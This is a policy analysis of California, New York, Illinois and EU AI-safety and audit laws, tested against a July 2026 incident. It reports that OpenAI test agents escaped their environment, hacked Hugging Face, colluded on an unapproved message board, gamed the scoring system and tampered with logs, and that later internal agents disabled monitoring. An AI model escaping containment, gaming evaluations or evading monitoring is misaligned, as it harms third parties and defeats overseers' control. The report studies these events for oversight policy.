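Earlier versions of California's SB 813 would have given auditors more influence. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began as a plan for private organizations to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a later version in which a state commission would have written minimum assessment standards based on legal requirements and advanced ones based on emerging best practices. Legislators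 removed the commission as well.

Under the final law, if a company is sued over harm from its AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for audits, though a much weaker one than the original bill offered.

AB 1405 deals with a narrower kind of work, the "covered AI audit", which assesses whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public registry. The conduct rules, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, are considerably more detailed than those in SB 315:

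- an auditor may not evaluate systems or controls that it designed or operated;
- people working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit continues;
- a firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- the report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence;
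- the auditor must keep its supporting records for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the Illinois bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company, but the enacted law lets them start as soon as the audit is finished. It also lets licensed accountants follow their profession's own rules instead of the act's main independence and reporting rules.

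The Government Operations Agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer a case to the Attorney General. But registration does not certify an auditor's competence. Auditors describe their own qualifications and methods, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to buy an audit, though some accounts could suggest that California now requires them. Ramos repeats the governor's office's description of the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, and CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organizations can assess compliance with state law. AB 1405's requirements are mandatory only for auditors. SB 813 doesn't contain finished standards, and it lets an organization qualify without doing compliance audits.

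The companies covered by SB 315 are the obvious customers for these auditors, but Illinois's audit requirement begins on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its designation criteria, and a year before California's registry opens. Unless California moves faster, as Newsom has since ordered it to, the first Illinois audits may go to firms that California has neither designated nor registered. An audit under Illinois law also might not count as a covered audit in California, because "state law" in AB 1405 presumably means California law. A firm that checked one framework against both states' laws would probably have to register.

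Virginia may follow Illinois. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia legislators have directed a state commission to study licensing for AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

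## What would each law have done about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 was then in force. The EU's duties for model providers also applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had not taken effect, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost two years earlier.

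None of these laws would likely have stopped the attack. They differ in how soon officials would have heard about it and what they could have demanded afterward.

### Who found the attack, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. It had reduced the models' refusals so that the test would show their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they reached it anyway, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

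Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own software.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The company wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams made contact. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed the unusual activity but did not realize what it was. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

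Reporting deadlines run from the date of discovery. OpenAI treated July 7 to 13 as the period of the incident, and it must have known of its role by July 21. If the attack was reportable, the deadlines would have fallen roughly as follows.

| Deadline | Discovery on July 13 | Discovery on July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act) | July 16 | July 24 |
| 5 days (EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches) | July 18 | July 26 |
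| 15 days (SB 53) | July 28 | August 5 |

The attack was shorter than even the shortest reporting deadline, so these rules could have helped officials investigate and warn others, but not interrupt it.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI voluntarily let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work on its premises over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's report.

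Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on Redwood's website that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board when they were supposed to be working separately. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's first account had emphasized the theft of test solutions, so the outside investigation changed the explanation and added detail.

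OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could redact the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* still objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation when its terms were so restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested making such access compulsory for incidents above a set severity.

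METR also wants companies to routinely log incidents of this kind and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of the laws discussed here would have required OpenAI to give METR access, though the European Commission can now send its own experts.

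### Did OpenAI have to report the attack under SB 53?

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident almost certainly do not apply. Two require a death or injury, and the public accounts of the attack mention none. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign of harm on that scale.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

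There is nevertheless a case that the fourth category applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Each part is open to argument:

- **Deception.** Breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. Trying to trick the scoring system is, but OpenAI could reply that a scoring system is neither a control nor a monitor. Greenblatt also mentions attempts to tamper with logs, which fit the definition better.
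- **The exception for tests.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a closed environment. It did not design the test to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack another company, so the exception probably does not apply.
- **Higher catastrophic risk.** OpenAI wrote that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". This helps the case for reporting. In OpenAI's favor, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

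The case for reporting seems fair but uncertain, and a company could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to file. The clearest public evidence of deception came from METR in late August, after the deadline would have passed, although OpenAI had the underlying records all along.

A later incident may fit the definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company had disabled monitoring. Those agents were doing ordinary internal work, so the exception for tests would be harder to invoke.

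Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report about the attack on Hugging Face, because such reports are confidential. Hugging Face could also have filed one with the Office of Emergency Services.

The office would have learned little from the basic form. It requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Because the form covers internal use, an incident can qualify before the developer releases the model.

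SB 53 might also apply without a reportable incident. A large developer must follow its published framework, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were also commitments in the framework, OpenAI may have violated the act. But SB 53 did not require anyone to audit OpenAI's controls, before or after the attack, and it gave no official the power to examine the models or stop the testing. OpenAI itself deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

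### The lawsuit California brought instead

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under two older laws. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play an indirect part in the case.

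Public nuisance law covers conduct, such as pollution, that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. If the state wins, a judge can order OpenAI to end the danger, a remedy called abatement.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties, and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. He may not have built the case around SB 53 because it offers only small civil penalties. The uncertainty over the fourth category may be another reason.

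OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

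If the complaint is right, three outsiders OpenAI had invited learned more about the attack in six days than the state had learned through its subpoenas by November. A subpoena is legally binding, but a company can contest it or answer it narrowly, and the state may have to go to court to get the rest.

Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sought an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A court could therefore restrict AI development without an AI law or a request from a regulator.

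### What the EU could do in July, and in August

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is unclear whether this duty applied. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI could argue that the intrusion had no such result. OpenAI could also rely on the act's exemption for research, though that defense is stronger for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June.

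In July, the Commission could ask for information but could not penalize a refusal. Since its enforcement powers began in August, it has sent OpenAI formal requests about the incident. The Commission might have to make OpenAI reactivate the prototype to examine it, and the research exemption could again be an obstacle.

The Code's outside evaluators would probably not have prevented the attack. They assess what a model can do before its release, but they do not have to inspect the environment in which the developer runs its own tests. They might also add to the danger, because someone has to contain the less protected versions they test.

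The Commission's power to withdraw a model also fits this case badly, because the prototype was never on the market. The Commission could try to require OpenAI to reduce the risk from its testing, but OpenAI would probably challenge its authority to do so.

### New York and Illinois

If the amended RAISE Act had been in force, the main difference would have been that OpenAI had 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. New York uses SB 53's four categories, so the same doubts about reporting would have arisen. The report would have gone to DIGIT, which could have asked questions but probably could not have compelled OpenAI to answer.

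The version of the RAISE Act that New York passed in 2025 would almost certainly have required a report. Its reporting rule covered failures of a company's controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even without deception or injury. The Attorney General and the homeland security division could also have demanded OpenAI's safety protocol almost in full. The act's ban on deploying dangerous models would not have applied, because using a model for testing did not count as deploying it.

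The answer on reporting would probably be the same under Illinois law. That leaves the question of whether the yearly audit would have found the problem.

An auditor would probably have missed the weakness that let the agents out, since it was previously unknown. Gaps in monitoring are easier to find. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An auditor who asked for records of who was watching the tests, and how quickly they responded to warnings, might have found weak supervision.

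The Illinois audit would have covered this only if OpenAI's framework or its public statements about catastrophic risk made claims about how tests were supervised. The auditor could have checked a public promise of constant oversight against the records, but without a specific promise, OpenAI might have received a clean report despite weak monitoring.

After the attack, the next audit could have examined whether OpenAI had followed its framework, though not necessarily whether it had reported the incident.

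### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

SB 1047 would also almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the attack to Attorney General Bonta within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Bonta could then have requested OpenAI's unredacted safety protocol and its full audit report, if there was one, without a subpoena.

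OpenAI might not have had an audit report by July, because SB 1047 would have given companies until the end of 2026 to hire their first auditor. The auditor would have checked whether the company could shut its models down and whether it had followed its safety protocol, both of which bear directly on the attack.

The bill's strongest duties are harder to apply. It required developers to take reasonable care before using a model for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation", and its ban on unreasonable risk had the same exception. OpenAI would have said that it was running an evaluation. The state could have answered that an evaluation running hundreds of agents with weakened refusals in an insecure environment was not reasonable. A court would have had to decide with little guidance from the bill.

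If the state had proved a violation, it could have asked for an injunction. It could probably also have sought the bill's main civil penalty, since the break-in at Hugging Face would likely have met the requirement of harm or an imminent threat.

The first two rows of the table describe the actual position. The other rows apply each law to the attack as if it had been in force. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on inference or that the parties could reasonably dispute.

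| Law | Status in July 2026 | Was the attack reportable? | Could officials demand documents or test the models? | Would an audit have covered the test controls? | Could anyone order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Uncertain; if so, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days* | Not under the act, though the Attorney General could use a subpoena | No audit required | Not under the act, though a court could under other laws |
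| EU AI Act | Duties in force, enforcement powers from August 2 | Uncertain; if so, to the AI Office, within five days under the Code* | No enforceable power in July; both from August, unless the research exemption applies* | Probably not, as outside evaluators test the model* | Not in July; doubtful for internal tests since then* |
| RAISE Act, passed version | Replaced in March 2026 | Almost certainly, to two state bodies within 72 hours* | The safety protocol, but no testing | No audit required | Probably not, as the ban did not cover testing* |
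| RAISE Act, amended | Not yet in effect | Uncertain; if so, to DIGIT within 72 hours* | No clear power* | No audit required | Not under the act |
| SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Uncertain, as under SB 53* | Probably not under the act* | From 2028, if the framework or public statements covered them* | Probably not under the act* |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Almost certainly, to the Attorney General within 72 hours* | The full protocol and any audit report, but no testing | Yes in part, though perhaps not by July* | A court could, if OpenAI had broken a duty* |

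## How would California combine state power with outside evaluators?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, SB 53 gave no California official the power to inspect the models or halt the test. Over the next five months, state officials developed a plan that would give the state emergency powers and place outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies. They developed it through an executive order in September, a report in November, and AB 1, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7. Legislators have not yet debated the bill.

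### The September executive order

Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on September 18, nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws under which California will designate and register AI auditors. The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models.

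The order sped up the state's work under both new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for independent verification organizations, the outside assessors that SB 813 provides for, by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It must complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by December 1, 2027. Illinois will start requiring audits a month later, so the firms that do the first audits there could already hold a California designation. Newsom could speed up his own agency's work but couldn't change the date AB 1405 starts to bind auditors, which is still January 1, 2029.

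He also gave the agency until November 16 to consult national experts and advise him on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- requiring all large frontier developers to have a designated verification organization on site, for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis;
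- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, such as those that large developers had recently reported.

The main advantage of working on site is that evaluators can find mistakes sooner. For example, the hypothetical company tested the wrong version of its model for biological weapons risk. An Illinois auditor might discover that mistake months after the release, while an on-site evaluator could notice it before the volunteers had finished the test.

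The order's verification proposal would have given private organizations a good deal of power. Companies' documents would have had to meet standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", so the organizations checking the documents would also have decided which standards were good enough. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), also mentioned having independent third parties write the companies' safety plans, whereas the order refers only to verifying them. An organization that wrote a plan and then verified it would be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids in the audits it covers.

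### The November report

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The four outside experts who advised on it were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

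The report's approach to standards departs from the order. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Baseline standards would fix the main weakness of audits that check a company only against its own plan. If California required companies to run every biological weapons test on the final version of a model with its refusals switched off, an evaluator could fail a company whose plan promised less. But someone in government would have to write that standard and keep revising it as testing methods improved.

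Newsom's office described the baseline as applying to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would include small firms that adapt other developers' models. None of the American frontier laws has tried to regulate such firms so broadly.

For emergencies, the report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown. These measures depend on each other because an order would achieve little if the company couldn't find and stop every running copy of a model, and a company that could do so might be reluctant to shut down a profitable product.

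The report also recommends a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The order had not mentioned this power.

These recommendations are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

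### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan has pressed for outside checks before. She chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection when it added a mandatory audit to SB 1047 in June 2024. The same committee added one to SB 53 a year later, but neither audit requirement became law.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's new bill, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would revise and rename SB 53. The table draws on her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and on Mowshowitz's reading of the bill in *RTFB* (2026).

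| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside check | None required | State-assigned embedded evaluators for large developers |
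| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services |

The new computing threshold matches the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would bring more companies under the act (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*), though most of the added companies would probably have only the lighter duties.

Switching from revenue to research spending would change which companies have the heavier duties. A young laboratory with high spending and little revenue would become a large developer, much as under the original RAISE Act. An established company with $2 billion in revenue that spends only $80 million a year on frontier models would stop being one. Spending is arguably the better guide to danger, since a laboratory can build a powerful model before it has many customers. However, companies already report revenue in their accounts,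 while they would have some room to dispute which research counts as "frontier".

Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. This is unusual because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as deaths or property damage, while recursive self-improvement is a way of developing models. Presumably a developer's risk assessments would have to address it even if nobody had been harmed.

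According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of the past year's losses of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would expand the definition of an incident to cover them. If the 24-hour deadline runs from discovery, as SB 53's deadlines do, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by July 22 at the latest, and by July 14 if it discovered its role on the last day of the incident.

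A company will seldom understand an incident within an hour, so reports made under the one-hour deadline would be very rough, perhaps only a phone call. That may be enough for an emergency service, which first needs to know that something is wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AB 1 would require large frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls them independent safety auditors. The state would assign these evaluators, whereas in Illinois the developer hires the auditor.

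Two companies had already begun voluntary versions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. In its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

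OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

No law required the companies to make these considerable concessions. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came from a visit of only six days, and people who stay longer can learn how a company normally behaves and more easily spot unusual behavior. The two arrangements are also a practical trial for AB 1, because the companies and evaluators will have to work out how to protect secrets without preventing useful reports.

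But each company chose its evaluators and negotiated their terms. A company could decline to renew an arrangement after an embarrassing report, or agree to a scope that leaves out its weakest area. It can also choose to have no evaluators. AB 1 would no longer let large developers choose their evaluators or opt out.

Having the state assign evaluators removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the bill's other terms for evaluators matter nearly as much. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't cover who would pay them, who could remove them, what they could examine, or who would receive their findings. Existing laws differ on these points.

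New York charges large developers for its oversight office, and California could fund evaluators with a similar levy. Even if a company paid its evaluators directly, it would have less influence over them than it would in Illinois, because it couldn't respond to a bad report by hiring a different firm.

A company that could insist on replacing an evaluator would regain some of that influence. The EU lets a company object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but the Commission decides.

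SB 1047 and the Illinois act guarantee auditors access only to "materials", while the European Commission can request the same access that a company's own employees have. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems closer to the EU approach.

SB 1047 has the company redact and publish a report, which is too slow when an embedded evaluator sees agents escaping from a test. The evaluator would need to be free to contact the state the same day, without asking the company first.

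Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to share its view of what is normal. The state could reduce this risk by moving them between companies, but each new evaluator would then need time to learn the company's systems, and companies would worry about the same person seeing several competitors' secrets.

METR already has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. California would probably want people with that experience, but it would need to decide whether an earlier agreement with a developer disqualified them.

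### Emergency orders, the new center and penalties

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. SB 53 does not give the office this power.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so an order to contain it would have helped only if the office had heard about it within that time. An order to disclose information could have been more useful, because the office might have obtained technical records while they could still help other companies protect themselves. However, OpenAI could have contested the order, as companies can contest subpoenas.

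The office would need AI specialists to judge whether an incident called for an order. Halting a widely used model by mistake would harm the businesses and public services that depended on it, but waiting for certainty could make the order come too late. The bill also provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of this expertise, though Bauer-Kahan's summary does not describe its duties.

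The summary includes "regulatory enforcement powers" but no penalty amounts, which the bill covers in a separate section. Those amounts will affect how seriously companies take the emergency orders. If the maximum stayed at SB 53's $1 million, a large company might find it cheaper to pay than to shut down its main product for a day. Companies would find it harder to ignore an order that a court could quickly enforce.

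### What returns from SB 1047

AB 1 revives some of the February 2024 version of SB 1047, which would have created the Frontier Model Division.

| | SB 1047, first text | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State body with new powers | Frontier Model Division | Office of Emergency Services, plus a new preparedness center |
| Developer's own risk assessment | Before training | Before internal use and before release |
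| Outside assessment | Optional, with the Division accrediting certifiers | Compulsory for large developers, with evaluators the state assigns |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| State's role in an emergency | Advising on whether to declare a state of emergency | Ordering a company to contain an incident or disclose information |

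Both bills have developers assess a model at an early stage, and both create a specialized public body. AB 1 would also give the state a stronger role in choosing outside assessors. Under the 2024 bill, a developer could have ignored the certifiers that the Division accredited, but AB 1 would require large developers to admit the evaluators the state sends.

The embedded evaluators are new, and they address the Division's greatest weakness, its reliance on companies' own certifications. An evaluator inside a company could compare what the company tells the state with what its engineers are doing, if the access terms allow it.

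Emergency orders are also new. AB 1 would let an executive agency issue the first order, a decision SB 1047's original text left to a court.

The 2024 bill was stricter than AB 1 in one respect, because it required developers to consider a model's dangers before training it. AB 1 requires an assessment only before internal use, so a developer could spend months training a dangerous model before the assessment was due, and thieves could steal the model during that time.

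### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode co-sponsored AB 1. Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author and that the California Department of Justice, which co-sponsors only a handful of bills a year, is also a co-sponsor. The department would presumably have to enforce much of the law, so its support suggests that it finds its current powers inadequate.

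Supporters argue that the public can't rely on companies to volunteer information about dangerous incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* similarly argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. AB 1 would address the same problem by having the state assign evaluators.

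Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports it based on what he has heard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and said he hoped Google would support it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. He also supports SB 27, the more aggressive Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which was introduced in December along with related bills including SB 11 and SB 13.

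Much of the opposing case comes from debates about other proposals. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary on a federal bill, O'Grady (2026) argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Critics warned that attackers could also use this "backdoor", and O'Grady sees the same danger in a kill switch.

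This argument is stronger against a switch that outsiders can operate remotely than against AB 1's emergency orders, because officials could order a company to stop a model without having technical control of it. The company would still need a reliable way to shut the model down and would have to protect that mechanism from hackers, but most developers presumably want one anyway.

Other critics object to regulation in general. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. They would probably object to lowering the computing threshold because the law would then cover more companies, even though the evaluators would go only to those spending over $100 million a year.

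Mowshowitz expects some people to call the bill regulatory capture, a way to help the leading companies by burdening their competitors. He replies that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. He is probably right about small startups, but the objection is stronger for a company that spends $110 million a year, because hosting evaluators would take a much larger share of its budget than of OpenAI's.

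There are also doubts about how much evaluators can do. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) wrote in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' internal tests and independent assessments with compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release. It argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing models that may have new capabilities. This argument is strong for biological or nuclear weapons, since an outside evaluator may not know which details are secret because they are dangerous. A state government may not know either, so California would probably need federal help with those tests even if it had evaluators in every large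 laboratory.

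## Do the reasons given for avoiding agencies and audits hold up?

Opponents of agencies and audits made much the same arguments in each state. Several of these arguments are partly right, but they are often stronger objections to a particular design than to outside checks in general.

### "There is no agreed standard to audit against"

NetChoice and TechNet both made this argument in Illinois. An accountant can check a company's books against rules that every accountant knows. Without equivalent rules for frontier AI, two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the one it expected to be more lenient. If legislators wrote a detailed standard into the law, it might be out of date within months.

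Leading advocates of audits accept the premise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that there are no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. Some of its authors work for organizations that could sell audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so this admission is more persuasive than the paper's general support for auditing.

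But the lack of a standard matters less for a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, because the company's own plan serves as the standard. METR has already done one of the tasks in the Illinois act. It read a developer's unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The levels are separate from the safety standard, so an auditor could use any of them when checking a company against its own plan or against government rules.

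| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness, and selective reporting of test results | Early to mid-2026 |
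| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate, sophisticated deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The 2027 dates assume large investments that might not have happened, but the scale still shows what a statute leaves open. An AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the company says, so she might not discover that the invented company ran its biological weapons test on the wrong version of the model. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and compare its decisions with its written policies, and would probably find the mistake.

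The Illinois audit doesn't match any single level. The auditor gets unredacted documents of the kind associated with AAL-2, but no express right to test the model, which even AAL-1 assumes. The audit report's methods section should help readers estimate how much assurance the audit provides.

The argument is stronger against SB 1047's audit of reasonable care. Consistent judgments would require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and private auditors have no obvious authority to do that. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies find efficient ways to meet it.

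### "There are too few qualified auditors"

The number of specialists is certainly small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the nonprofits and government institutes dedicated to this work employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body, so developers can't simply hire it as their auditor.

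Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on how many companies need audits and how thorough the audits are. When the EU's Code of Practice was drafted, its safety chapter was expected to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Suppose, using invented team sizes, that ten companies each needed eight auditors for three months a year. That would take 240 person-months of work, or 20 people working full-time. If each company instead had a permanent team of fifteen, the total would be 150 people. The present workforce therefore looks large enough for yearly audits, but permanent teams at every large developer would take up a large share of it.

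Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think evaluators could probably cover the industry at the lower levels by drawing on universities and large professional firms, but could not immediately provide the highest level to every developer. They also warn that requiring more than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners.

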